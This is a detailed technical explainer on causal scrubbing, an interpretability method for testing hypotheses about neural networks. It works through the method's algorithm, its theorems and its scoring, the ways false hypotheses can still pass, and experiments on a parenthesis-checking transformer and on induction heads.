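The opposite error appears in the earlier one-neuron model with the features x₁ and x₂. When a, b, p and q are all 1 and e is 0, the model's only error is the interference term 2·x₁·x₂. Its mean squared error is 4, because the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher can redraw the interference as two nodes, each equal to x₁·x₂. If both nodes take their values from the same random datum, the error is still 4. If each node takes its value from its own random datum, the two terms partly average out and the error falls to 2. The scrubbed model then looks better than the real one, although the network has not changed. Redwood Research describes this effect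 in general terms, as a way for noise in a model to look less harmful than it is.

Sharing a datum within each node avoids both errors here, but it is only one possible convention. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual input for all unimportant paths. Redwood also allows a hypothesis to specify that all unimportant values must come from the same datum.

### A different version of the algorithm

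Unlike Redwood's default, the version in Geiger and colleagues' 2025 work on causal abstraction draws a fresh source input for each unimportant parent and then scrubs that parent recursively. In the OR example, A's second and third numbers would come from two different data points. C would get each of its three numbers from a different data point, perhaps producing (4, 7, 2), a combination that may not occur in the dataset.

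This undermines one of Redwood's reasons for resampling. In Redwood's version, C's activation is always one that the network produces on some real datum, so its distribution stays the same. In the printed version, C may receive combinations of inputs that never occur, and its activations may look unusual. The printed version therefore also tests the claim that correlations inside the unimportant part of the network do not matter, which the researcher may never have intended to make. It also takes far more compute, because the recursion continues through the unimportant nodes and follows every path in the network.

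The two versions assign data to the important nodes in the same way but draw the data at different points. Redwood's function draws a separate datum for each important parent, and each datum must match on the value of that parent. Geiger and colleagues' algorithm draws one source that matches on the node itself and uses it for all the node's important parents. It then draws a matching source for each parent before the recursion continues.

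These two arrangements fail when combined. The pseudocode in Chan and colleagues' early write-up draws separately for each parent but requires each datum to match only on the node itself. When D′ is True, A could then get (1, 9, 2) and B could get (8, 0, 4), since the OR is True on both. But A′ is False on (1, 9, 2) and B′ is False on (8, 0, 4), so the replacement would make D compute False even in a network that works exactly as the hypothesis says. Matching only on the node was presumably a slip, because the description in the same write-up matches on the parent, as does the code in the version Redwood published in December 2022.

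### What scrubbing preserves

So many independent draws might give the network inputs that make no sense together. Redwood proves two results about what the draws preserve and scramble. Both assume that the researcher has given every node of G a counterpart in I and treeified both graphs.

For example, in a three-item dataset where the OR is True on every item, D's datum can be any of the three.

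| Datum | A′ | B′ |
|---|---|---|
| u = (5, 6, 7) | True | True |
| v = (8, 0, 4) | True | False |
| w = (1, 9, 2) | False | True |

Lemma 1 states that the values reaching each node of the interpretation have the same joint distribution in a scrubbed run as in an ordinary run on one random datum. Here D′ receives (True, True), (True, False) and (False, True) a third of the time each. It never receives (False, False), because no datum in the set has that combination. If A's and B's data were independent random draws, that combination would appear in one run out of nine.

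The proof first shows that each node's datum, considered on its own, has the same distribution as a random draw from the dataset. This holds for the base by definition. For A, the algorithm picks at random from the data that have the same value of A′ as D's datum. D's datum is u or v two thirds of the time, and A then gets u or v with equal probability, so each has probability 1/3. If D's datum is w, A must also get w, so w has probability 1/3 too. The same argument works at every step from the output back to the inputs.

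The second part of the proof concerns the joint distribution of a node's inputs. A's datum gives A′ the same value as D's datum does, and B's datum gives B′ the same value as D's datum does. D′ therefore receives the same pair of values it would receive on D's datum. Since D's datum is an ordinary random draw, the pair has its usual distribution.

The lemma covers only the values in the interpretation. A's activation may also contain the size of the first number, and B's the size of the second. Scrubbing breaks any relationship between these sizes beyond what A′ and B′ capture. If the network relies on that relationship, its performance can drop.

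Theorem 2 states that causal scrubbing introduces as much randomness as Lemma 1 allows. It measures randomness by entropy, which is highest when outcomes are hardest to predict. Among all ways of assigning data to the copies of the input that satisfy the lemma, scrubbing has the highest entropy. Leaving aside the irrelevant inputs, a scrubbed run in the three-item example chooses one datum for A and one for B, with these probabilities:

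| | B gets u | B gets v | B gets w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets u | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| A gets v | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| A gets w | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

This distribution has an entropy of about 2.92 bits. An ordinary run, in which A and B always get the same datum, also satisfies Lemma 1 but has only about 1.58 bits. Giving the eight possible pairs equal probability would yield 3 bits, slightly more than scrubbing, but the lemma would fail. Both A′ and B′ are True in four of those pairs, so D′ would receive that combination half of the time instead of a third.

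To prove the theorem, Redwood cuts the tree near its output and moves the cut past one node at a time, towards the inputs. Call the node's inputs X, its output Y, and the values on all the other edges along the cut Z. Write H for entropy and M(X; Z | Y) for how much X and Z reveal about each other once Y is known. Since X determines Y, the entropy after moving the cut is

H(X, Z) = H(Y, Z) + H(X) − H(Y) − M(X; Z | Y)

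The first term is the entropy before the move, which earlier steps have made as large as possible. Lemma 1 fixes H(X) and H(Y), so the experimenter can't increase them. The only remaining term, M, can't be negative, and scrubbing makes it zero because the draws upstream of a node depend on the rest of the tree only through that node's value. Each move therefore reaches the highest entropy available. If the number of possible inputs is finite, only one distribution reaches this maximum.

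The same formula splits the total entropy into the entropy of the interpretation's output and the information lost at each node. In the example, the output is always True, so it contributes nothing. D′ receives 1.58 bits and outputs none, so it contributes 1.58. A′ and B′ each turn 1.58 bits into 0.92 and contribute about 0.67 apiece, for a total of 2.92. Scrubbing has more freedom at nodes that discard more information, and none at nodes that only copy their input.

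The theorem means that a researcher can't make a hypothesis look better by choosing replacements that change little, since the hypothesis and the dataset determine the distribution. The researcher can still make it look better by writing an interpretation that discards very little information. Redwood has considered limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce this entropy, which would reward more specific explanations, but had no settled proposal in 2022.

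### Exponential cost

Tracing every path takes a lot of computation when an interpretation repeatedly splits and rejoins. In a diamond, one node feeds two others, whose outputs meet again in a fourth. If n diamonds are chained so that each ends where the next begins, the graph has 3n + 1 nodes but 2ⁿ paths. Ten diamonds have 31 nodes and 1,024 paths, while thirty have 91 nodes and more than a billion paths.

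In the comments under their post, Redwood's researchers confirmed that the running time can be exponential in the size of the interpretation, and said they had tried several times to fix this. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also calls causal scrubbing impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, because there are exponentially many paths and each requires running part of the network. The paper introduces ACDC, an automatic search that removes an edge whenever this does not make the hypothesis much worse. ACDC can test each candidate quickly because it considers only a small class of hypotheses, but it has many edges to search through. Causal scrubbing can also test what information a node represents.

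Testing a single path takes much less compute. *Observable Propagation* (2023) uses path patching to measure the importance of individual paths, and its implementation avoids treeification. It can carry the altered hidden state along the chosen path, one edge at a time, and compare the final output with the original. This shortcut doesn't work for a scrubbing hypothesis with many branches, because each copy of an important node may have a different datum and so a different activation.

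One possible remedy is to sample only a small random part of the tree in each run. For example, two paths through a node could usually share one datum and only occasionally get separate ones. Each run would then be computationally feasible, and over many runs every pair of paths would sometimes get separate data. The scheme might still miss errors that appear only when many paths differ at once, and how much of the full test's power it would keep is an open question.

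### Exact matches and scarce data

The sampling step requires exact matches, so for continuous quantities or very specific features of text it often finds no other datum that matches. The algorithm then draws the original datum again, and the activation doesn't change.

Even if few data match at one node, the test can still work further back. Suppose the dataset contains u, v and w together with (2, 1, 6), the only datum on which the OR is False. With (2, 1, 6) as the base, D has to keep that datum, but A can still get a new one because A′ is also False on w. The test therefore loses its power at some nodes and keeps it at others, and we can't tell which from an overall score.

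The simplest way to find matching data is rejection sampling, or drawing at random until something fits. If one datum in 10,000 has the required property, this takes about 10,000 draws on average. Redwood notes that experimenters avoid this problem if they can produce matching data another way. For artificial sentences built from a template, they may only need to fill in the same name and vary the rest. For ordinary web text, they would need a way to write new passages that have the property and still resemble the dataset.

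Redwood also acknowledges that it is inconsistent for the method to require exact matches when researchers in practice accept hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately. As a possible generalisation, Redwood has experimented with weighted swaps, where the hypothesis assigns a probability to each replacement. A datum with the value 5.0 could then be replaced often by one with 5.1, rarely by one with 5.5, and never by one with 8.

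Since these probabilities can vary continuously, an experimenter could search for good hypotheses with gradient descent. But Redwood found several ways to define the union of two weighted hypotheses and no obvious reason to prefer one.

Approximate matching can also break Lemma 1. Suppose that three data have the values 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and that each is replaced, with equal probability, by itself or any datum within 0.1. All three can be replaced by the middle one, so it comes up with probability 4/9 instead of 1/3. Small differences can also accumulate. If two successive nodes both represent the number, 5.0 can become 5.1 at one node and 5.2 at the next, although the rule would not permit that swap directly. A researcher who uses weighted swaps therefore has to choose probabilities that preserve each node's usual distribution of data, and decide how much drift along a path the hypothesis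 allows.

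## How scrubbing is scored and how false hypotheses pass

The scrubbed expectation, which is the average of the behaviour f over many scrubbed runs, should stay close to the ordinary average if the hypothesis is right. For a hypothesis h and a dataset D, Chan and colleagues write this as:

E_scrubbed(h, D) ≈ E[f(x)]

A single number makes it easy to compare dozens of hypotheses, but a false hypothesis can also produce the right average in several ways.

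### From an average to a percentage

A scrubbed loss of 0.7 means little until we know how well the model normally does and how badly it could do. Redwood Research therefore converts it into the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (E_scrubbed − E_random) / (E_model − E_random) × 100%

E_model is the loss of the original model, and E_random is its loss after the experimenter shuffles the labels across inputs. If the model's loss is 0.2 and the shuffled loss is 2.2, a scrubbed loss of 0.7 gives a score of (0.7 − 2.2) / (0.2 − 2.2), or 75%. Shuffling the labels has the same effect as scrubbing the hypothesis that the model's output does not depend on its input, so that hypothesis scores 0%.

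The result isn't a true percentage, because it can be negative and can exceed 100% if the scrubbed model does better than the real one. Exceeding 100% is also a mismatch. Redwood describes the result as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses.

The zero point, which is the model's loss on shuffled labels, is also lower than one might expect. Suppose half the labels are True and the model always gives the right label a probability of 99%. Its log loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) is about 0.01. With shuffled labels, it is confidently wrong half of the time, and its loss rises to about 2.31. A model that ignored the input and always answered "50%" would have a loss of 0.69, which is about 70% on this scale. Redwood knew that shuffled labels give a higher loss than an uninformed guess, but chose them as the baseline because the aim is to explain why the model makes the guesses it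 makes.

### What the score ignores

The score does not depend on the interpretation's output, because scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose source inputs. In the running example, a researcher could redefine D′ as "neither number exceeds 3". The interpretation would then give the opposite answer on every input, but the score would stay the same. An interchange intervention would reveal the reversal, because the experimenter compares the network's output with the interpretation's.

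The score also doesn't reflect how the loss is spread over the inputs. Redwood considered comparing the full distribution of the network's behaviour before and after scrubbing, but decided against it because researchers would then have to explain any noise in that behaviour too. Even a network with random, untrained weights would need a detailed explanation, although it does nothing interesting.

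A commenter under Redwood's appendix objected with the example of a network that has learned to output sin(x), which a researcher evaluates on data where every label is 0. Over a full period, sin(x) and cos(x) are equally far from 0 on average. So if scrubbing changed the output from sin(x) to cos(x), the hypothesis would recover 100% of the loss, even though the output had changed almost everywhere.

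One of Redwood's authors replied that this is a matter of choosing f. If f is the loss on those labels, the question is why the network does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does just as badly. To find out why the network follows the sine curve, a researcher should measure its distance from that curve. The reply is fair, but a researcher can follow this advice only if they already know which function the network has learned, and the commenter was worried about cases where nobody knows.

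### Adding four digits in 24 orders

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the score on small graphs they built by hand. The right interpretation of such a graph is the graph itself, while nobody knows a trained network's right interpretation for certain. With hand-built graphs, the researchers could introduce errors into the right interpretation and see whether the score got worse.

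In the first test, the input is four random digits from 0 to 9, and the graph adds them from left to right, as ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the digits, and scrubbed each with 10,000 resamples. The loss was the squared error of the total. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, and shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2.

All 24 interpretations return the same total, so their final outputs can't distinguish them, but their partial sums differ. Suppose an interpretation adds x₀ + x₂ first. On the array [4, 9, 6, 1] this sum is 10, so the first node may take its value from any other array where x₀ + x₂ is also 10, such as [7, 2, 3, 5]. But the node actually adds the first two digits, so it passes on 9 instead of 13 and the total is wrong.

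The loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. Swapping the first two digits made no difference beyond sampling noise, which is correct because x₁ + x₀ = x₀ + x₁.

This is good evidence that the score can rank hypotheses as well as accept or reject them. But the conditions were favourable, because the graph's output was always correct and a swap could only leave its loss at 0 or raise it.

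### Errors that cancel

When a model makes mistakes, a swap can also correct one. Scheurer and colleagues show this with an example where the input is two bits and the label is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The model returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second.

Scrubbing keeps the second bit of the base input and draws the first at random, with these results:

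| Base input | Label | Model's answer | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, although the hypothesis names the wrong bit. The scrubbed model does worse on some inputs and better on others, and the changes add up to zero, which the researchers call cancellation. The experiment measured 0.51 after scrubbing, which they attribute to sampling noise.

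They count this as 100% of the loss recovered. The percentage is strictly undefined, because the model's loss is no better than its loss on shuffled labels, so the formula divides by zero. One could also say that such a model has no performance to explain.

Their second example avoids both problems. The input is an array such as [4, 9, 6, 1], whose last entry is always 1 or −1, and the label is the sum of the entries. The graph computes the sum and then adds 2 by mistake, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last entry is irrelevant.

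On [4, 9, 6, 1] the label is 20 and the graph outputs 22. If scrubbing replaces the final 1 with −1, the output becomes 20, which is correct. On [4, 9, 6, −1] the label is 18 and the graph outputs 20. Replacing the final −1 with 1 changes the output to 22, an error of 4. Each replacement happens in a quarter of the runs. In the other half, the final entry keeps its value and the error stays at 2. The average error is therefore still 2, compared with 6.0 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

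The cancellation depends on both the graph's mistake and the loss function. Without the extra 2, the same swaps would raise the average error from 0 to 1. If the researchers had squared the errors, the average would have risen from 4 to 6, and they would have seen from the score that something was wrong.

Scheurer and colleagues recommend caution with models that do poorly on the task, and looking at the loss on individual inputs. In the second example, the average error after scrubbing is 1 on arrays that end in 1 and 3 on arrays that end in −1, so separating the two groups makes the problem obvious. Redwood's researchers told them that Redwood had also started looking at individual losses. A commenter suggested averaging the absolute value of each input's change in loss, which serves much the same purpose. This gives 0.5 instead of 0 for the XOR model, and 1 for the sum.

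But such a check also rejects hypotheses that Redwood wants to accept, including the earlier one that leaves the one-neuron model's interference unexplained. Swapping the interference between inputs changes the individual errors, but these changes also cancel out in the average.

In the comments under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one person thought it was a mistake to compare the original and scrubbed networks with the labels, since two networks can be equally far from the labels and still give very different answers. They preferred to measure how far the scrubbed outputs are from the original ones. The reply was that researchers often want to explain an average, for example to predict whether a model's good performance will carry over to new data, and that understanding random interference doesn't help with this.

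The commenter answered that a component with no net effect on one dataset can have a large effect on another. A leftover circuit that memorised some training examples might add harmless noise on the first dataset and ruin the model's answers on the second. This seems the stronger argument if the purpose is to predict behaviour on new data, because the average can be the same for harmless noise as for a mechanism whose helpful and harmful effects happen to cancel out on the test set.

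### Different algorithms inside one node

A score of 100% can also mislead when nothing cancels. Another hand-built graph takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The hypothesis has a single node that checks whether x₀ > x₁. The two conditions always agree on this data, so the scrubbed loss is 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels.

Scheurer and colleagues regard the hypothesis as correct but not specific enough. A node in the interpretation stands for a whole piece of the network, and scrubbing tests only which function that piece computes. A reader who sees "x₀ > x₁" may wrongly assume that the network compares the numbers directly.

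This can matter outside the test data. A commenter noticed that the two conditions agree only if both numbers have the same sign. For x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −3, x₀ is larger, but 1/2 is not less than −1/3. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

The proposed remedy is to write more specific hypotheses, which works when two algorithms have different intermediate results. Quicksort and mergesort both sort a list, so a hypothesis with one node called "sort" fits either. Quicksort picks one element, the pivot, and separates the smaller elements from the larger ones, while mergesort sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. Suppose a researcher adds a node for mergesort's sorted first half, but the network runs quicksort with the first element as its pivot. The lists [3, 1, 4, 2] and [1, 3,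 4, 2] have the same sorted first half, (1, 3), so the hypothesis permits swapping that node's value between them. But the corresponding node in the network holds the elements smaller than the pivot, which are 1 and 2 for the first list and none for the second, so the swap ruins the output.

However, adding detail to the hypothesis doesn't solve the problem with the reciprocals. A hypothesis with separate nodes for x₀ and x₁ would still pass, because scrubbing gives the same result whether a node computes 1/x₀ or holds x₀.

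### Features that usually occur together

Similarly, a researcher who mistakes one feature for another that nearly always accompanies it may see only a small drop in the score.

Suppose a node detects feature P, and the network's answer is right whenever the node's value is right. A researcher thinks the node detects feature Q. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, and P and Q agree on 95% of inputs. Scrubbing picks a source input with the same value of Q as the base input. The two inputs also have the same value of P if P agrees with Q on both or on neither, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. The scrubbed network is therefore wrong 9.5% of the time. Shuffled labels would make it wrong 50% of the time, so the mistaken hypothesis recovers 81% of the loss.

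More generally, if the features agree on a fraction a of the inputs, the score is (2a − 1)². At 99% agreement the score is 96%, which a researcher could easily mistake for the result of a correct hypothesis with a little noise.

Redwood Research calls this a common way for a hypothesis to be partially correct, and says that how much it matters depends on how much reliability one needs. The most direct remedy is to use a dataset where P and Q agree only half of the time, on which the mistaken hypothesis would score 0%. But a researcher who doesn't suspect that P is the real feature has no reason to collect such data.

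### Harmful parts that scrubbing removes

Two other failures on Redwood's list arise because resampling can remove something that was hurting the model.

In the first case, a network uses a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, and other components weaken the rule's effect. GPT-2 small has such components for the sentences about Mary and John. Some heads copy the right name to the output, and "negative name mover" heads lower the same name's score. On sentences where the copying rule gives the right answer, the negative heads only make the model's performance worse.

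For example, suppose the copying heads raise the score of "Mary" by 4, the negative heads lower it by 1, and a component the researcher overlooked raises it by 1. The total is 4. The researcher proposes that only the copying heads matter. Scrubbing replaces the other two contributions with ones from a different sentence, which affect a different name and have almost no effect on the score of "Mary". The total is still about 4, so the hypothesis looks complete even though it leaves out two components.

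Checking individual inputs doesn't help, because a false hypothesis can score correctly on every one. A Redwood author gave the example of the function sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). A hypothesis that includes one positive term and omits the other two gives the right output for every x, because the omitted terms cancel. They still cancel after scrubbing if both are computed from the same source input, as they are by default.

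The second failure comes from drawing related errors independently. Splitting the interference in the one-neuron model into two nodes with separate sources lowers the mean squared error from 4 to 2, as calculated earlier. Redwood points out that this lets a researcher neglect something useful elsewhere.

For example, let the task be to predict x₁² + x₂² + x₃, where x₃ is a third independent feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The model outputs (x₁ + x₂)² + x₃. Its x₃ term is correct, so its mean squared error is still 4, all from the interference term 2x₁x₂. Under a false hypothesis, x₃ is irrelevant and the interference is split in two. Replacing x₃ with its value on another input adds 2 to the error, while splitting the interference removes 2. The scrubbed error is therefore also 4, and the hypothesis passes even though it omits a feature that the model uses.

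### A hypothesis that supplies the answer

An interpretation can also contain information that the network doesn't have, and the choice of source inputs can then carry this information into the scrubbed run. Redwood Research illustrates this with a guessing game. The input is a number and a game mode, EASY or HARD, each equally common. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash, which is the output of a function that scrambles the number thoroughly. The model may answer 0, 1 or "I don't know", for these rewards:

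| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model can't compute hashes, so its guesses are right half the time. Guessing in EASY mode scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. Guessing in HARD mode would score 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, so the model outputs "I don't know" in that mode and scores 0. Its average over both modes is 0.25.

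The false hypothesis describes the model correctly in EASY mode but incorrectly describes it as giving the right answer in HARD mode. The interpretation has a single node for the output, so scrubbing replaces the model's answer on one input with its answer on any input where the interpretation has the same value.

If a HARD base input has the correct answer 0, the interpretation's value is 0, so the source's value must also be 0. Half of the matching sources are HARD inputs with the correct answer 0, on which the model outputs "I don't know" and scores nothing. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 0. That guess may be wrong for the source, but it is right for the base and scores 10. The average score on HARD inputs therefore rises from 0 to 5.

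On an EASY base input, half of the sources are HARD ones that change the model's guess to "I don't know", which lowers the average reward from 0.5 to 0.25. Averaged over both modes, the scrubbed reward is (5 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.625, more than ten times the model's actual reward.

A researcher who looks for agreement in both directions would reject the hypothesis, since 2.625 is far from 0.25, so strictly this is not a false acceptance. The mismatch becomes a problem if someone treats a higher reward as a better score, for instance in an automatic search for hypotheses. The surplus can also hide a false claim elsewhere that lowers the reward, just as the reduced interference hid the missing x₃.

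### One prediction among many

Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, commented on these failures under Scheurer and colleagues' post. In his view, causal scrubbing is best understood as a way to work out one very demanding prediction of a hypothesis, which is that making all the permitted swaps leaves the average unchanged. If the prediction fails, something is wrong with the hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can still make a true prediction. He regretted that Redwood had presented the method as a test of hypotheses.

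This is also his answer to people who say that causal scrubbing is too strict. Someone who proposes a structure for a network is committed to its implications, so he didn't see how the hypothesis could be true if the prediction failed. He was less sure about intermediate scores. In a comment on Redwood's main post, he wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what "loss explained" meant. He wanted to judge explanations by their uses instead, such as whether they help a researcher construct adversarial inputs.

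If the full set of swaps yields only one prediction, an experimenter can also look for other predictions that the hypothesis gets wrong. Redwood proposed having an adversary do this by adding details to the hypothesis, which rules out some of the swaps. If the added details change the average considerably, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

Here is what such an adversary could do in the examples above:

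| Example | Real average | After scrubbing | Detail that the adversary adds | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.5 | 0.5 | the first bit matters if the second is 0 | 0.25 |
| Score of "Mary" | 4 | 4 | the negative heads matter | 3 |
| Split interference | 4 | 4 | both halves share a source | 6 |
| Hash game | 0.25 | 2.625 | the game mode matters | 0.25 |
| Sum with +2 | 2 | 2 | any finer sorting of the inputs | 2 |

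In the XOR example, the result depends on which detail the adversary adds. If the adversary specifies that the first bit always matters, scrubbing changes nothing and the average error stays at 0.5. With the detail that the first bit matters only when the second bit is 0, the model keeps its correct answers on 00 and 10, while scrubbing still corrects half of its errors on 01 and 11. The average error falls to 0.25 because no new errors cancel these corrections. Under the true hypothesis, that the model returns the first bit, the average error would stay at 0.5 whatever the adversary added.

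The last row is a problem for the scheme. A commenter under the *Practical Pitfalls* post expected an adversary to expose both of the post's cancellation examples, but an adversary who only divides the inputs into finer groups can't expose the sum. Within any group, swaps from 1 to −1 and from −1 to 1 are equally common, so the errors of 0 and 4 always balance.

Another commenter described a stronger adversary, who can pick the worst replacement and use it every time. If the last entry always becomes 1, the average error rises to 3 and the hypothesis fails. But the activations then lose their usual distribution, which Redwood used resampling to preserve. Taking the worst case may also make it harder to tell how wrong a hypothesis is, because one bad swap can dominate the result.

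Redwood doesn't expect any version to work like a proof checker, which verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Its researchers suspect that rejecting all false explanations is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient algorithm for it probably doesn't exist. They treat an explanation as an argument that stands until someone finds a consideration against it, and the adversary's role is to look for one. The explanations that survive might be too complicated for people to understand. Redwood is less worried about this because many of the uses it has in mind involve programs or AI systems that work with explanations directly.

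The more serious obstacle is that no one has yet solved how to combine hypotheses whose graphs divide the network differently. In the one-neuron model, an adversary might want to add a claim about the sum that the neuron receives, p·x₁ + q·x₂, but the researcher's expanded graph has no node for that sum. So an adversary limited to the researcher's graph can miss the details that graph leaves out.

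## Tests on a parenthesis checker and on induction heads

Redwood Research published causal scrubbing together with tests on two small trained transformers. One classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and the other predicts the next token of web text. Nobody knew the correct interpretation of either network beforehand, so the researchers had to judge their hypotheses by their causal scrubbing scores.

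### Three heads that check parentheses

The first network has three layers with two attention heads each. It reads up to 40 parentheses between a start marker and an end marker, and gives its answer at the start marker. It correctly classifies 99.99% of the random strings it was tested on, about 26% of which are balanced.

One way to check whether a string of parentheses is balanced is to read it from right to left, adding 1 to the depth for each closing parenthesis and subtracting 1 for each opening one. The string is balanced if the depth ends at 0 and never falls below 0. The researchers thought that the network runs these two tests separately and also checks whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. The extra check is redundant, because a string that starts with a closing parenthesis always fails one of the other two tests.

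| String | Equal numbers? | Starts open? | Depth never negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes |
| `())(` | yes | yes | no |
| `()))` | no | yes | yes |
| `)()(` | yes | no | no |

Redwood first claims that only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) each check that the string has equal numbers of open and close parentheses and starts with an open one. Head 2.1 checks that the depth is never negative.

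To test this, the researchers rewrote the network as a much smaller graph. The residual stream just before the final classifier is a sum, so they gave each of the three heads its own node and merged the other terms into one. Each head's node contains everything upstream of that head, so head 1.0 appears both on its own direct route to the output and inside the node for head 2.0, which takes layer 1's output as input. These two copies can have different activations in a scrubbed run, which would be impossible if the hypothesis were about nodes.

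Suppose the base input is `(())`. Head 1.0 can take its activation from `())(`, head 2.0 from `(()))(` and head 2.1 from `()))`, because each string passes the test its head is supposed to perform. The remaining terms can come from any string, such as `)))(`. None of these four strings is balanced, but if the claim is right, the network should still output "balanced".

The claim recovered 93% of the loss. An earlier version, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, had recovered 88%. Adding the check on the first parenthesis roughly halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers noted that they would not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing, because few strings pass one version of the test and fail the other.

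### From three heads to 51 inputs

The second claim is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information only from the position of the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 has written the proportion of parentheses that are open. The token embedding at that position shows whether the first parenthesis is open. The hypothesis now keeps only the paths through these two sources and lets all other input to the two heads come from other strings. It also splits head 0.0's output into a formula for the proportion and a residual, and lets the residual vary freely. Together, the first and second claims recovered 88%.

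As a control, the researchers replaced head 0.0's output on these paths with its output on a random string. This still recovered 84%, so head 0.0's whole contribution along these paths, which the second claim is about, adds only about four percentage points.

The third claim is about head 2.1, which reads every position. Each position is supposed to encode whether the depth is negative there, so causal scrubbing can draw a separate string for every position. This makes the test very demanding, because head 2.1 reacts to a failure anywhere and one misleading position is enough to make the network answer "unbalanced". For example, if each draw had a 2% chance of being misleading, 40 draws would include at least one misleading position 55% of the time.

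The first version of this claim recovered 77%, and the network was heavily biased towards "unbalanced". The researchers had assumed that head 0.0 attends evenly to the current position and everything after it, but on closer inspection they found that it also attends a little to earlier positions. Adjusting the proportion in the interpretation to match raised the score to 84%. The adjusted interpretation gives the same final answer as the old one on every string, so the improvement must have come from its intermediate values.

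| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

All three claims together recovered 72%. A run used at most 51 inputs: four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 (40 parentheses and two markers), and one for the remaining terms. The losses are roughly additive, since 0.53 and 0.68 sum to 1.21. As Redwood expected, the score fell as more specific claims permitted more replacements.

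Part of the shortfall probably comes from a path that the hypothesis leaves out. The researchers had some evidence that head 1.1 also detects strings whose depth goes negative, and passes this information to head 2.0 through the first parenthesis. Under the second claim that path is unimportant, so scrubbing destroys any information it carries.

### A constant answer scores 87%

A model that ignores its input and gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of about 0.57, which is 87% on this scale. By that standard, the full hypothesis, at 72%, is much worse than no explanation at all, and the first two claims together score barely above the baseline.

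One of the researchers raised this comparison in the comments and regretted leaving it out of the results. They still thought the explanation was meaningful, because the network is extremely confident and scrubbing preserves that confidence, so a few confident mistakes raise the loss more than constant uncertainty would. They expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's answers to be less confident would bring its loss well below the constant model's, though they hadn't tried it. The accuracy gives this some support, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time and the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without a very extensive justification.

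One score on the parenthesis checker also rose for a bad reason. Starting from the version that recovered 77%, the researchers made the third claim more specific by splitting what head 2.1 reads at each position into separate terms. The score rose to 81% with two terms drawn from different strings, and to 84% with four. Some strings carry hints of imbalance even at positions where the depth test passes, and mixing terms from several strings averages these hints out. The earlier problem of independent draws averaging out an error therefore also occurs in a trained network. The researchers rejected both improvements because the more specific hypotheses also permit drawing all the terms from the same string, and an adversary who did so would bring the score back to 77%.

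### Query, key and value

The second network has two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Two heads in its second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, look like induction heads, and head 0.0 mostly attends to the previous token.

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and copies more of the value from positions whose keys match better. In the example about Nathan, the final "N" supplies the query, and the earlier "athan" supplies the matching key and the value to copy.

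In the simple account of induction, the query comes only from the embedding of the current token, "N"; the key comes only from the previous-token head's output at "athan"; and the value comes only from the embedding of "athan". A node-level claim that the induction heads matter would not specify these sources, since all three vectors enter the same heads.

The researchers tested the account on web text in which the last token of the context came from a chosen list. They chose tokens for which, on average across the text, looking for earlier occurrences of the token gave better predictions than word-pair frequencies alone. They did not check whether induction would help in each particular passage, so a good explanation also had to cover what determines when the network uses induction.

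*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a different zero point for its percentages from the one used for the parenthesis checker. The original loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads got their outputs from another text. Each score is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers. On a scale based on shuffled labels, the same results would score much higher. If the shuffled loss were 5, for example, removing the induction heads' information altogether would still score about 99%.

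The test is also less demanding because it doesn't swap activations that are supposed to mean the same thing, whereas the test on the parenthesis checker did so at every position. The interpretation here is the network's own graph with some edges removed, and every node passes on its full value. The important paths therefore always carry the base text, and all the unimportant ones carry one other text.

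| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Average effect of the first layer | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
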